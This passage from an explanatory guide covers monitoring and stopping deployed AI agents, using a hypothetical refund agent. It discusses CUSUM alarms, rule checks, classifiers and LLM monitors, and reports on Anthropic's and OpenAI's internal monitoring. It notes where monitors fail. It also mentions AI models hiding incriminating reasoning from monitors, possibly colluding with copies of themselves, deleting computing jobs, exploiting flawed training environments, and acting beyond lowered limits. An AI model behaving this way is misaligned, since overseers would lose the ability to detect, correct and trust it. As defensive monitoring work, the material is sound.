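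Suppose the shop wants to detect a rise in its error rate from 1% to 3%. An error is three times as likely at 3% as at 1%, so each error adds ln 3, or about 1.0986, to a running total. A correct decision is slightly less likely at 3% (0.97 against 0.99), so each one adds ln(0.97/0.99), which subtracts about 0.0204. The total never falls below zero, and the alarm goes off when it reaches a chosen level *h*:

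new total = max(0, old total + score of the latest decision)

Without the floor at zero, the total would keep falling during periods of good performance. At an error rate of 1%, it would fall by an average of 0.0092 per interaction and reach around −5,500 after a good month. A new fault would then take three weeks to bring it back to zero.

Once the error rate is 3%, the average change per interaction is:

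0.03 × 1.0986 − 0.97 × 0.0204 ≈ 0.0132

With an alarm level of 12, detection takes about 912 interactions (12 / 0.01316). The shop handles 833 interactions an hour, so detection takes 1.1 hours, and the fault causes about 18 extra wrong refunds in that time.

Setting the level lower reveals the fault sooner but causes more false alarms. If the error rate stays at 1%, the average interval between false alarms is at least *e*^*h* interactions, where *h* is the level. This minimum is 162,755 interactions, or about eight days, for a level of 12, and 148 interactions, or about 11 minutes, for a level of 5.

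These are guaranteed minimums, and the real intervals are much longer. At a 1% error rate, the total rises from zero about once every 219 interactions, because it stays at zero for an average of 100 interactions until the next error and then takes about 119 to fall back. Roughly one rise in 104 reaches 5, and one in 114,000 reaches 12. Multiplying 219 by 104 and by 114,000 gives the estimates in the last row.

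| | Level 5 | Level 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Interactions until detection | about 380 | about 912 |
| Time until detection | 27 minutes | 1.1 hours |
| Extra wrong refunds by then | about 8 | about 18 |
| Guaranteed minimum for the average interval between false alarms | 148 interactions | 162,755 interactions (eight days) |
| Estimated average interval between false alarms | about 23,000 interactions (just over a day) | about 25 million interactions (over three years) |

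Lowering the level from 12 to 5 would save about ten refunds, or $800, each time a real fault occurred, but somebody would have to investigate a false alarm almost every day. For most shops, 12 is the better choice.

An ordinary threshold can match this speed. If the shop raised an alarm whenever more than 2% of an hour's decisions were wrong, it would usually notice the fault within an hour or two. But it would also have a false alarm about once a week, compared with one every few years for CUSUM. CUSUM is optimal in the sense that no test with the same rate of false alarms has a shorter worst-case delay, provided the assumed error rates are correct. *Many Steps into One* (2026) traces the proofs of this to Lorden in 1971 and Moustakides in 1986.

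The total in a CUSUM designed to detect a rise to 3% tends to grow only if the true error rate is above about 1.8%. At 1.5% the total tends to fall, so an alarm requires several errors close together, which takes between two and three days on average. If the agent's normal rate had always been 1.5% and the shop had wrongly estimated it at 1%, those alarms would all be false, and they would come every two or three days instead of every three years.

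The calculation also assumes that errors are independent. The runs in a fleet often fail together (see the section on repeated faults), so a small, short-lived shared fault will sometimes make the total jump. The shop should test the alarm level on its own past data before relying on these figures.

### When nobody knows which refunds are wrong

A larger problem with CUSUM is that it can only be used as intended if the shop knows at once whether each decision was wrong, and the shop may not find out for weeks.

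Real monitoring systems use a proxy, which is something they can measure immediately and that tends to change when the error rate does. A common choice, according to *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026), is a score from another model that judges the output. But a change in a proxy doesn't prove that the agent's work has got worse. Naveed and colleagues make the same point about shifts in a model's predictions.

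A proxy also slows detection. Suppose a checking model flags 60% of wrong refunds and 5% of correct ones. When the true error rate rises from 1% to 3%, the share of flagged refunds rises only from 5.55% to 6.65%. A CUSUM adjusted to these rates, again with a level of 12, needs about 11,000 interactions to detect the change, which takes 13 hours instead of 1.1. This assumes that the checking model doesn't make the same mistake as the agent.

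People can also review a random sample. If they check 200 refunds a day, reviewing 912 cases takes four and a half days. A level of 5 makes more sense here because it needs only about 380 cases, or two days. False alarms then come about every 23,000 cases, which is almost four months at this rate.

Proxies can perform badly, as tests on language models have shown. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* tuned a CUSUM (cumulative sum) detector on GPT-4o-mini and applied it unchanged to two other models. It detected 6 of 18 drifting conversations with one model and 1 of 18 with the other. A simpler threshold on a different measure detected 11 and 16, but it also raised false alarms in 6 and 3 of the 12 conversations without drift.

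Dubey's monitors also use CUSUM. They add up how surprising each step is compared with healthy runs, which can be done without knowing the right answer. They caught most abrupt changes of goal in four of the five sets of runs that contained them. But every monitor that scored the surprise of single steps missed agents that moved away from their goal slowly. If each step looks like a normal continuation of the last, it adds almost nothing to the total.

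### What a clean sample proves

If the reviewers check 300 refunds chosen at random and find no mistakes, the agent could still have an error rate of 1%. An agent with that rate would pass this review about 5% of the time, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049.

The rule of three generalises this. If *n* randomly chosen cases contain no errors, reviewers can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/*n*. For 300 cases the limit is 1%, which at the shop would mean up to 200 wrong refunds a day. To lower the limit to 0.1%, the reviewers would need 3,000 cases with no errors.

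The rule assumes that reviewers recognise every mistake. If they miss half of them, the error rate could still be as high as 2% after 300 clean cases. A reviewer who also works from the old policy would pass all 400 extra wrong refunds, so no sample size would reveal them.

### When a broken system hides its errors

A system can be so badly connected that its individual mistakes don't show up in any signal. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (Boston, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with an agent system for auditors that was supposed to check company documents for inconsistencies.

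The researchers generated a bundle of ten files for each of 120 fictional manufacturing companies, including invoices, purchase orders and bank statements. Twenty bundles were clean, and the other 100 each contained one planted error: a wrong total, a wrong unit price, or a quantity, supplier or date that didn't match. The errors came in four levels of difficulty. The researchers also ran a clean version of each of the 100 bundles with errors, for a total of 220 runs.

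The researchers knew of two defects in the system. It didn't pass on each document's type, so a later stage read every document as an invoice. The stage that should have compared documents received none and reported "pass" every time. The system produced no findings about any document, whether or not it contained an error.

The monitors checked for the planted errors indirectly, using the system's telemetry, such as how completely it had extracted the data and how long each stage took. The researchers divided the monitors into three groups by scope.

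| Scope | What the monitors examined | Findings | Variation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within a run | Each document, by fixed rules or against others in the run | 10,136 | 0.02 |
| Across runs | One run against the others | 97 | 1.25 |
| Structural | Documents processed against documents expected | 220 | 0.00 |

The last column is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the number of findings per run divided by the mean. The first value is for the monitor that produced nearly all the findings within runs. That monitor found about 46 problems in every run because the system made the same mistake with every document that wasn't an invoice. Findings across runs appeared in only 41% of runs, which suggests an intermittent problem. Variance can therefore help distinguish permanent defects from intermittent ones, even when nobody knows the right answers.

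Variance did not separate the runs with planted errors from the clean ones, although Boston and colleagues had also expected it to. Across the 100 pairs, it was impossible to tell from the monitors' findings which documents contained an error. When the system misreads almost every document in the same way, one wrong total makes no visible difference.

An alarm based on a baseline can also miss errors that were already present when the baseline was set. If the researchers had taken these runs as normal, the baseline would have been 46 problems per run, and no alarm would have gone off. The structural monitor avoids this weakness because it compares what the system processed with what it should have received. The shop could do the same by checking that the agent reads the policy version in force.

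To decide which findings people should see, the researchers adapted a four-level severity scale from a US military safety standard. Catastrophic failures stop the automated work, critical ones go to a person, marginal ones get periodic sampling, and software handles negligible ones. In the experiment, 243 findings were critical and 10,210 were marginal. Sending people only the critical findings cut the number they had to review by a factor of 43.

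The reduction is less impressive than it sounds. Of the 243 critical findings, 220 came from a flaw in the simulator, which counted hidden files created by macOS as missing documents. The other 23 all came from one monitor. The researchers assigned a severity to each monitor in advance, so the split mostly reflects which monitor produced a finding. The experiment didn't test whether those 23 findings were more harmful than the rest, and the routing didn't use the full method's other two factors, probability and exposure.

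The testbed has other limits. Using invented documents let the researchers know where every error was, but real documents would be messier, and the study covers only one system, two defects and one audit procedure. The defects hid the planted errors completely because they affected every run in the same way. A defect that damaged only long documents would probably leave errors in short ones detectable. Boston and colleagues expect monitors to start detecting individual errors once a company has repaired the connections, but they haven't tested this yet.

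## Checking runs with rules, models and people

Most of the signals in the previous section describe many runs at once. If the number of refusals fails to rise after a policy change, the shop still has to find out which runs went wrong. It can check each run with formal rules, a small classifier or a language model, and have people read the runs that these checkers flag.

Run 7041 is a useful test. In that run, the agent refunded a lamp on day 20 under version 6 of the policy instead of version 7. Suppose the confirmation message also promised the customer 20% off the next order, a discount the shop doesn't offer.

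### Formal rules

A formal rule is a condition precise enough for an ordinary program to test. Runtime verification tests such rules while a system is working. After every event, the program returns "satisfied" if nothing later in the run can break the rule, "violated" if nothing later can repair it, and "undecided" otherwise.

The table shows run 7041 checked against three rules: the identity check must come before any payment, every policy lookup must return the version in force, and the agent must send a confirmation.

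| Event | Identity check before payment | Policy version in force | Confirmation sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order lookup | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
| Policy lookup, version 6 | Undecided | Violated | Undecided |
| Decision to grant | Undecided | Violated | Undecided |
| Identity check passed | Satisfied | Violated | Undecided |
| Payment of $80 | Satisfied | Violated | Undecided |
| Confirmation message | Satisfied | Violated | Satisfied |

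The rules catch the outdated policy before the agent pays, in time to hold the money, but they miss the discount. A rule that searched messages for the word "discount" would overlook "a fifth off" and flag a message explaining that no discount is available.

Ferrando (2026) states in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* that if two runs have identical records but deserve different verdicts, a monitor that reads only those records cannot judge both correctly. The policy rule therefore needs records of both the policy version the agent read and the version in force.

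Ferrando points out that a model's statement that an action is approved is not evidence of approval. For refunds above $100, the rule should read the approval from the system where the employee gave it. The rule should also check the run ID, because otherwise an approval for one customer's refund could be accepted for another's.

Leaving events out of a monitor's input can change what a rule means. Suppose a rule accepts an approval only if it came within the last six events. If an engineer stops sending routine lookups to the monitor to save money, six events will cover a longer period, and an old approval may count as recent.

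A "violated" verdict can also last longer than the shop wants. Suppose the agent requests a $150 refund without approval and the payment system rejects it. The rule "never request an unapproved refund" stays violated for the rest of the run. If the shop blocks every payment after a violation, the agent can't make the refund even after an employee approves it. Ferrando solves this by checking whether the current request is allowed and keeping the history of violations separately for audit.

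### Classifiers

A classifier is a model that sorts its input into categories, usually after training on labelled examples. The shop could train a small one on steps that its staff have marked as good or bad. The classifier would give each new step a score from 0 (good) to 1 (bad). In run 7041, the lookups and the payment might score below 0.05, because they look like the same steps in thousands of good runs. The message with the discount might score 0.6 if staff had marked similar promises as bad.

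A classifier can recognise wording that no rule covers. But it produces a score without an explanation, and it may do badly on kinds of fault that weren't in its training examples. If it is given only one step at a time, it also can't compare the delivery date in one step with the policy in another.

Giving classifiers more context can help. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tested classifiers designed to stop Anthropic's models from helping people make weapons. Checking each answer together with its question more than halved the rate of serious failures, compared with using separate classifiers for questions and answers, but cost 50% more to run. The comparison of failure rates rests on 2 failures against 13, in hundreds of thousands of attempts.

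Small classifiers are fast enough to check a step before it happens. Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026) estimate in *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token* that a chip they are designing could return a safety verdict within a millisecond, 38 to 39 times faster than a current Nvidia chip. The check would therefore take about 40 milliseconds or less on the Nvidia chip, which customers wouldn't notice.

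The classifier that needs the least computation is a linear probe, which calculates a weighted sum of numbers inside the agent's own model. The model already computes these numbers to produce its text, so the probe adds almost no work. In an example by Cunningham and colleagues, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a small separate language model needs about 8 billion. Anthropic reported in 2025 that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model. Companies that rent a model from a provider usually can't see its internal numbers, so probes are mainly an option for providers and for companies that run their own models.

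### A language model that reads the whole run

Given instructions on what to look for, a language model can read a full trace and write a verdict with reasons. It would probably flag the discount in run 7041 if its instructions listed the shop's current offers. It could also count the days since delivery, but it would accept 20 days if the only policy it had was version 6, from the trace. If it also had version 7, it would probably catch this fault too, but a rule does that with less computation and gives the same answer every time.

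A model is more useful than a rule for questions that need judgement, such as whether the agent answered what the customer asked or pressed someone to drop a valid claim. It can't judge anything missing from its input, such as whether a payment arrived. Its written explanation can direct a reviewer to the right step, but may not reflect what led to its verdict, just as an agent's own account may not reflect what led to its actions.

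Having a model read every run uses a lot of tokens. In the earlier storage example, each refund run contained 6,000 tokens of text, and the agent's own model calls used 21,000 input tokens. If the same model read every finished run once, input tokens would rise by 29%.

| Checker | Judges well | Cannot judge | Result on run 7041 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal rule | Order of events, amounts, dates, versions | Meaning of free text | Catches the old policy, misses the discount |
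| Classifier scoring each step | Steps that resemble known faults | Unfamiliar faults, or links between steps it sees separately | May catch the discount |
| Language model reading the run | Meaning, and how the steps fit together | Facts missing from its input | Probably catches the discount, and the old policy only if it has the new one |

A more thorough model can also raise more alarms. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a report on the risks of its Claude Mythos Preview model, compares a monitor's results before and after it began to write out its reasoning before giving its verdict. After the change, the monitor flagged 100% of invented dangerous transcripts, up from 92%. It also flagged 1% of ordinary internal traffic, up from 0.3%, though the traffic may also have changed in the meantime. It flagged five of seven real transcripts that involved reckless behaviour or security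 risks, down from six. Seven transcripts are too few to show that the monitor got worse at such cases, but it clearly didn't match its perfect score on the invented ones.

### Why most alarms about rare faults are false

Some faults are rare but serious, such as sending one customer's address to another. Suppose this happens in 1 run in 100,000, and a monitor catches 99% of these runs but wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. The monitor would raise about 100 false alarms for each real fault it caught.

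The shop has 20,000 runs a day, so it can expect 0.2 serious faults a day, and the monitor raises a true alarm about once every five days. It also flags 0.1% of the other runs, which makes 20 false alarms a day. Only about one alarm in 100 is true:

share of alarms that are true = (0.00001 × 0.99) / (0.00001 × 0.99 + 0.99999 × 0.001) ≈ 1%

How far the shop can trust an alarm depends on both the monitor's accuracy and how common the fault is, which is known as the base-rate problem. After the refund policy changed, 3% of the agent's decisions were wrong. At that error rate, an equally accurate monitor would have a very different share of correct alarms.

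| | Rare serious fault | Wrong decisions after the policy change |
|---|---|---|
| Share of runs with the fault | 0.001% | 3% |
| Faulty runs a day | 0.2 | 600 |
| True alarms a day | about 0.2 | 594 |
| False alarms a day | 20 | 19 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 1% | 97% |

When faults are rare, raising the catch rate to 100% would add only one true alarm every 500 days, while halving the rate of false flags would spare reviewers ten alarms a day. For even half of the alarms to be true, the monitor could wrongly flag no more than about 1 good run in 100,000.

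The shop would also have trouble confirming that the monitor catches 99% of real cases. These occur once every five days, so collecting 100 would take 500 days. Even then, the shop would need another way to find the cases the monitor missed. The practical alternative is to plant invented cases and count how many the monitor flags.

### A cheap check first

In a two-stage design, a cheap checker examines every case and passes suspicious ones to a more expensive checker. If the two checks cost *c*₁ and *c*₂ per case, respectively, and the first passes on a share *f* of cases, the average cost per case is *c*₁ + *fc*₂.

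Anthropic's weapons classifiers show how much this can save. The first generation required 23.7% more computing power than running the model without them, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, and the new version requires about 1% more. Cunningham and colleagues describe the intermediate steps. They first had a small classifier check everything and pass about 10% of exchanges to a classifier three times as expensive. If the larger classifier costs 1 unit per exchange, the average cost is:

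0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43

The small classifier accounts for 77% of this compute, so the researchers replaced it with a linear probe, which uses almost none. In a one-month trial on real traffic, the probe sent 5.5% of exchanges on to the next stage, so the average compute per exchange fell to about 0.055, an eighth of what it had been.

The two-stage design accounts for only part of the reduction in computation. The first step cut the computation needed for checking by a factor of 5.4 compared with using one large classifier for everything, but a newer large classifier and more efficient processing had already cut it by a factor of three.

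Anthropic also reports that the share of harmless queries refused fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the 0.38% comes from the original study. When Cunningham and colleagues compared the two systems directly, the older one refused 0.073% of real traffic, so the improvement was closer to a third. The newer system uses less computation but still held up in testing, with one serious failure found in about 198,000 attempts. However, these classifiers look for a narrow range of dangerous subjects, and a shop shouldn't expect to recognise wrong refunds with as little computation.

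In a two-stage system, the second stage cannot catch faults that the first one misses. Suppose the shop's first-stage classifier catches 95% of serious faults and passes on 5% of good runs. A language model then checks about 1,000 runs a day instead of 20,000. If it catches 99% of the faults it receives, the system catches 94% overall. If it wrongly flags 2% of the good runs it receives, people still get about 20 false alarms a day. To reduce these to two, the model would have to wrongly flag only 0.2% of those good runs, and the runs that the first stage passes on are probably harder to judge than average.

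The shop also has to decide how many runs to pass on. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) describes a system in which a classifier that needs little compute settles the clear cases and passes uncertain ones to a stage that needs more. Passing on more cases takes more compute but misses fewer harmful ones. In the paper's tests, tripling the margin of uncertainty barely changed a combined measure of misses and false alarms on four of five kinds of data. On the fifth, where the classifier had an unusually low cut-off, most cases went to the second stage and the time per check rose from 59 to 75 milliseconds. The margin therefore needs testing together with the cut-off.

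### How Anthropic and OpenAI check their own agents

Both companies use language models to check the agents that work for their staff. Much of this is offline monitoring, in which a model reads records of what an agent has already done, too late to prevent it.

In April 2026, Anthropic described a system in which models flagged about 1% of the internal traffic they read. For one of its two monitors, a second stage removed 95% of the flags and summarised the most worrying of the rest. Researchers read around 50 runs a week in total. If the same percentages applied to the shop's runs, the monitor would flag 200 a day and the second stage would leave ten for people to read.

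To test the second stage, Anthropic added five transcripts from an internal exercise to a day of real traffic, and four of them reached the researchers. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 28% to more than 99%.

The second stage also filtered out two real accidents in which Mythos Preview had deleted large numbers of computing jobs. The first monitor had flagged both. Anthropic thinks the second stage probably dropped them because it concentrates on a few especially dangerous kinds of behaviour. A company that also wants to find ordinary errors has to tell the filter to keep them.

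Anthropic checked a larger share of some kinds of traffic than of others. One monitor read all output with extended reasoning from the most common agent programs, while another read only 0.2% of some other kinds of traffic. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's account of the company's next report, lists the same percentages and the same figure of about 50 runs a week for human review. At the end of August, Anthropic announced that it had extended offline monitoring to most other internal uses of agents built on its leading models.

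OpenAI had broader coverage, announcing in March 2026 that it was monitoring 99.9% of its internal coding traffic with GPT-5.4 Thinking, then its most powerful model. The monitor had access to the whole conversation, including the agent's tool calls and reasoning, and people received the more serious cases within 30 minutes. The unmonitored traffic came mainly from custom or local set-ups.

The system monitored tens of millions of runs in its first five months, according to the technology news site SecurityBrief New Zealand. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, many of them from OpenAI's own tests, and no real conversation reached the highest level of severity. That is roughly seven alerts a day, few enough for people to read each one carefully.

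A 30-minute wait is short for a human review, but the shop's agent handles about 417 requests in that time, so the outdated policy would cause another eight wrong refunds before anyone looked. OpenAI hopes to make the checks fast enough to run before the agent acts.

Using a strong model to read everything is also costly. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it extended this monitoring to all external use in which the model uses tools. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) mentions a "significant compute cost" but gives no figure. Anthropic's 1% is therefore a poor guide to the cost of such monitoring.

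### What a match with employees' reports proves

OpenAI says its monitor flagged every interaction that employees had reported separately, and found others that they hadn't. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, argues that this proves little if employees catch only obvious cases.

Suppose 100 runs contain serious faults. Employees report the ten most obvious, and the monitor catches those ten and 30 others. Judged by the employees' reports, the monitor's catch rate is 100%, but its actual rate is 40%. The reports would give a fair estimate only if employees were equally likely to notice every kind of fault.

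The problem would be worse at the shop, because customers have no reason to report a refund they didn't deserve. A monitor could catch every error that customers complain about and still miss all 400 extra refunds issued each day under the old policy.

GovAI recommends that companies publish the share of outputs they monitor in each kind of use, and the share of planted cases that reach human review. The second figure matters because a later filter can discard a correct flag, as Anthropic's deletion incidents show. GovAI criticises Anthropic for reporting only how often its monitors flag planted cases. The test with five transcripts partly addresses this criticism, but a useful estimate needs more planted cases. If the shop planted 60 cases and all of them reached a reviewer, it could be 95% confident that the system misses fewer than about 5% of similar cases, though real faults may be harder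 to spot than planted ones.

### The limits of human review

A reviewer can manage 20 false alarms a day at first, since at ten minutes each they take three hours and 20 minutes. But the reviewer will typically see about 100 false alarms for every true one, so dismissing every alarm without reading it would be right about 99% of the time.

Alert fatigue is the tendency to take alarms less seriously after many false ones. There is little direct evidence about it in people who review AI agents. As a hypothetical example, if a monitor flags 99% of serious faults and a reviewer with alert fatigue wrongly dismisses one in five of those alarms, together they would catch about 79% of serious faults.

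Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) reports that human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms, so those environments stayed in use longer than they should have. Training environments are simulated tasks with automatic scoring, and Anthropic's models learn partly by practising in them. A flawed environment can reward a model for cheating.

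By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them, and a person had to make a decision about each one that was flagged. In April it stopped all changes for about a month to rebuild the system. During that pause it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems such as broken tasks and opportunities to cheat, and restored them only after they were repaired.

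Anthropic doesn't say how often reviewers made this mistake, and it doesn't attribute the mistake to fatigue. The reviewers were also judging environments, not agents' runs. Still, the case shows that a reviewer can dismiss a correct alarm. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag and trying to make its flags more accurate. The shop could require a written reason for each dismissal and have a second person recheck a random sample.

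A shared fault can give reviewers many alarms with the same cause. After the policy change, the monitor in the earlier table would raise about 613 alarms a day, which would take 102 hours to review at ten minutes each. Nearly two-thirds would come from the same outdated page. If software first grouped the alarms by policy version, a reviewer could read a few from the largest group and find the cause within an hour.

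### When the monitor resembles the agent

One objection to OpenAI's use of GPT-5.4 Thinking to check its coding agents is that a monitor built on the same model as the agent, or a closely related one, may share its blind spots. Some critics also worry that a model acting against its developer's wishes would not report another copy of itself.

An OpenAI researcher who works on the system agreed that such collusion is a concern and that the company needs to test for it. But the researcher argued that the strongest models are currently the best main monitors, because most of the misbehaviour OpenAI sees comes from agents that are too eager to finish a task. The researcher added that several monitors, including older models, check each run.

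Using several monitors is sensible, but older models from the same company may make many of the same errors (see the section on repeated faults), so a different kind of checker may add more. Cunningham and colleagues found that a linear probe and a separate classifier made more independent errors than two separate classifiers of different sizes, even though all were trained on similar data. Averaging the scores of the probe and the classifier caught more harmful exchanges than either did alone. A rule that compares policy versions differs even more, because it doesn't depend on a language model's interpretation.

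The number of false alarms and missed faults also depends on how the shop combines the monitors. If it raises an alarm whenever either of two monitors flags a run, and each wrongly flags 0.1% of good runs, it will have up to 40 false alarms a day instead of the 20 it would have with one monitor. If it requires both to agree, it will have fewer false alarms but miss every fault that either monitor misses. If it averages their scores, as Cunningham and colleagues did, a strong warning from one monitor can outweigh a score from the other that leans slightly towards no fault.

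Monitors that rely on an agent's written reasoning may also become less effective as models change. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its reasoning, and could sometimes avoid detection when researchers told it to try. In OpenAI's other tests, Astra was less likely to break safety and security restrictions. A falling number of alerts could therefore mean that the agent is behaving better, that the monitor is missing more, or both. To check the monitor, the shop can plant the same set of known faults again after each change of model and see whether the monitor still catches them.

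## Stopping a fault and undoing its effects

Suppose that on the morning of 2 September, a day after version 7 of the refund policy took effect, a monitor shows that the shop's agent is still reading version 6. The alert doesn't correct the fault, so the agent will go on paying about 17 undeserved refunds an hour until somebody intervenes. Cruz (2026) points out in *AI Runtime Infrastructure* that a log of a failure helps people understand it but doesn't correct it.

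| Step | What the shop needs from its records | Where the step can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the action | The proposed payment, before it reaches the payment system | The monitor reads runs only after they have ended |
| Pause the run | The run ID and every step so far | A request to another company is already on its way |
| Halt the fleet | A list of all the agents at work, including helpers they have started | A helper keeps running after its parent has stopped |
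| Return to the previous version | The versions of the agent, model, prompt, tools and data, and when each changed | The fault is in something that didn't change |
| Find every affected case | A detail that the faulty runs share, such as the policy version | The shop kept that detail for only a sample of runs |
| Repair each case | The identifiers of payments, messages and notes | The action can't be reversed |

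The shop can hold payments or halt the fleet before it knows the cause, but it has to know which component is at fault before it can go back to an earlier version. Replacing version 12 of the agent with version 11 would not help here, because both would read the same saved copy of the policy. Going back also does not remove what the faulty version wrote, such as notes in customers' files that mention 30 days.

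### Making sure a stop works

*The Law of Stop* (2026) argues that instructions and training can't reliably make an agent stop, so a company needs controls that the agent can't change or disable. For example, the shop could withdraw the agent's credentials, the digital keys that give it access to the payment system. The payment system would then reject any further refunds the agent tried to issue.

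Agents can also obey too readily. *The Law of Stop* mentions an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges on a stranger's instructions. The stranger had only changed their display name to match the owner's. A stop control therefore has to check who is using it.

Stopping an agent may not stop the helper agents it has started. Reid and colleagues recommend that the stop signal pass down to every helper, and that each helper have a time limit in case the signal never arrives. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a design in which cancelling an agent's authority also invalidates every credential derived from that authority, including those of the agent's helpers.

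Withdrawing permission has no effect on an agent that checks its permission only once. Reid and colleagues give the example of a purchasing agent with a $20,000 limit. Its owner lowers the limit to $10,000 during several days of negotiation, but the agent checked the limit only at the start and closes a deal above $10,000. For refunds, the safest time to check permission is immediately before each payment.

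### Actions already under way

Suppose the shop halts the fleet just after an agent has requested an $80 refund and before the payment system has replied. When the agent restarts, it can't tell whether the customer has received the money. If it sends the request again, the customer may get $160. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* contrasts this blind retry with reconciliation, which treats the payment as uncertain until the payment system provides evidence. The shop can do this only if its records and the payment system's use the same number to identify the request.

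Restoring an agent from a saved copy of its earlier state creates a similar risk. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes the agent's own information from the changes it has made in the world. If an agent paid a customer at 14:02, restoring its 14:00 copy erases its record of the payment but doesn't return the money, so the agent may pay again. One remedy is to keep a separate log of irreversible actions and have the system check it after a restoration. The weakness of this design, as *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* notes, is that someone has to identify which actions are irreversible.

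### Repairing what the agent did

Once the shop has listed the affected refunds by policy version and delivery date, it can take compensating actions, since it usually can't erase the refunds. A compensating action offsets an earlier one, such as a correction sent after a wrong message. According to *POLAR* (2026), database researchers developed this approach in 1987. They gave each step of a long transaction its own compensating action, for use if a later step failed.

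*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) applies the idea to agents. Developers pair each action with its compensation in advance, and the system logs actions as they happen. If the task fails and can't be recovered, the system runs the compensations for the logged actions in reverse order. The agent's model doesn't have to work out how to undo its actions, when it might make another mistake.

Some compensations work only for a limited time. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) proposes that each tool come with a declaration of how its actions can be reversed, by whom, at what cost and for how long. For the shop's payment tool, the declaration might be that staff can cancel a refund free of charge for two hours, after which the customer has to agree to return the money. Some actions can't be reversed. If the agent sends one customer's address to another, restoring the original file doesn't undo the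 disclosure.

Research on agents has given repair little attention. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information over long periods, found that only 27 of 435 works provided any way to roll back. It recommends linking each outside effect to the records that justified it, so that a bad record can be traced to a limited list of effects to repair.

The shop also has to decide whether a repair is worth making. After one day of the old policy, it could ask 400 customers who had done nothing wrong to return $80 each, or it could write off $32,000 and correct only the notes in their files. Wrongly refused refunds are easier to repair, because the shop can pay them. Either way, it would be sensible to repair a few cases first and check the results, since a mistake in the repair program would affect the same customers a second time.

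### Limits that work without people

A spending cap stops payments when their total reaches a set amount. If the shop refuses 2,000 of its 20,000 daily requests, it pays about 750 refunds an hour, totaling $60,000. A cap of $72,000 an hour would leave room for a busy period. If a fault then made the agent pay every refund twice, spending would double to $120,000 an hour. The cap would stop payments after 36 minutes, with $36,000 already paid in duplicates.

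A narrower limit in the payment system, capping total refunds for each order at what the customer paid, would work much faster because it would block the first duplicate. Neither limit would catch the outdated policy, because it leaves total spending unchanged.

A rate cap limits the number of actions in a given time. It can contain an agent stuck in a loop. Reid and colleagues also suggest capping the number of helper agents and the calls they make to outside services.

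A circuit breaker halts work automatically when a signal, such as the share of failed payments or the running total of a CUSUM test, crosses a set level. Reid and colleagues describe graduated responses that slow the work down before pausing the whole system. The shop could also stop only payments and still let the agent look up orders and answer questions.

Some signals are stronger grounds for stopping agents than others. A payment based on an outdated policy is wrong by definition, so a single case can justify a stop. But a circuit breaker that tripped whenever runs got longer would often stop agents that were working properly.

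The shop could also hold every refund for 24 hours before sending the money. It could then cancel all the wrong refunds if it found and stopped the fault within a day. If the fault went unnoticed for 14 days, the shop could cancel only the last 400 of 5,600 refunds. Every customer would wait an extra day for the money, including those whose refunds were correct.

### The cost of stopping a healthy fleet

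Halting the fleet disrupts work even when the alarm is right. If each of the 833 requests an hour took an employee ten minutes, the shop would need about 139 people to replace the agent, so most shops would have to let the requests wait.

Let *p* be the probability that the fault is real, *H* the harm that a one-hour halt would prevent if it is, and *S* the cost of that halt. Stopping is worthwhile on average if:

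*p* × *H* > *S*

Suppose each delayed request costs the shop $1 in goodwill and extra work, so *S* is $833. The outdated policy costs about $1,333 an hour, so the shop should halt the whole fleet only if it is more than 62.5% sure that the fault is real.

If the shop holds only requests for orders delivered 15 to 30 days earlier, which are 2% of the total, *S* falls to about $17. Three employees could handle the held requests. The hold would prevent the same harm, so it would be worthwhile at a probability as low as 1.25%. A company that can stop a small part of the work can therefore act on much weaker evidence, provided its records show which part is suspect.

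More serious errors also justify earlier action. If each error cost $8,000, halting the whole fleet would be worthwhile at a probability of about 0.6%. But *Law at the Speed of AI* cites the legal scholar Kolt's observation that terminating an agent in a high-stakes setting may itself cause significant economic loss. A company that depends on an agent needs another way to do the work before it can stop the agent without such a loss.

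### Releasing a change in stages

In a staged rollout, a company releases a change to a small share of the work and expands the release if the signals stay normal. Suppose version 13 of the refund agent misreads some delivery dates, which raises its error rate from 1% to 3%. The CUSUM test from the section on early warning needs about 912 interactions to detect the increase.

If the shop knew at once which decisions were wrong, staging would hardly reduce the number of errors. At any level of exposure, about 18 extra errors would occur before the test raised an alarm, because it needs the same amount of evidence. Collecting that evidence would take longer at 1% exposure.

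In practice, reviewers need time to mark decisions as right or wrong, and someone then has to respond to the alarm. The new version keeps running during these delays, which the table assumes total three days.

| Share of requests handled by version 13 | Time to collect 912 interactions | Extra errors in that time | Extra errors during the three-day lag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.6 days | 18 | 12 | 30 |
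| 10% | 11 hours | 18 | 120 | 138 |
| 100% | 1.1 hours | 18 | 1,200 | 1,218 |

At $80 per error, the shop would lose about $2,400 at 1% exposure and $97,000 at full release. But testing at 1% takes more than a week with the lag, and if version 13 is an improvement, 99% of customers have to wait for it.

Staging doesn't catch every fault. A fault that affects one run in 10,000 has only an 18% chance of appearing in ten days at 1% exposure. Staging would also miss the outdated policy, because both versions of the agent would read the same saved copy. The shop would have to treat a new policy as a separate release and check that the first few agents to use it had received it.

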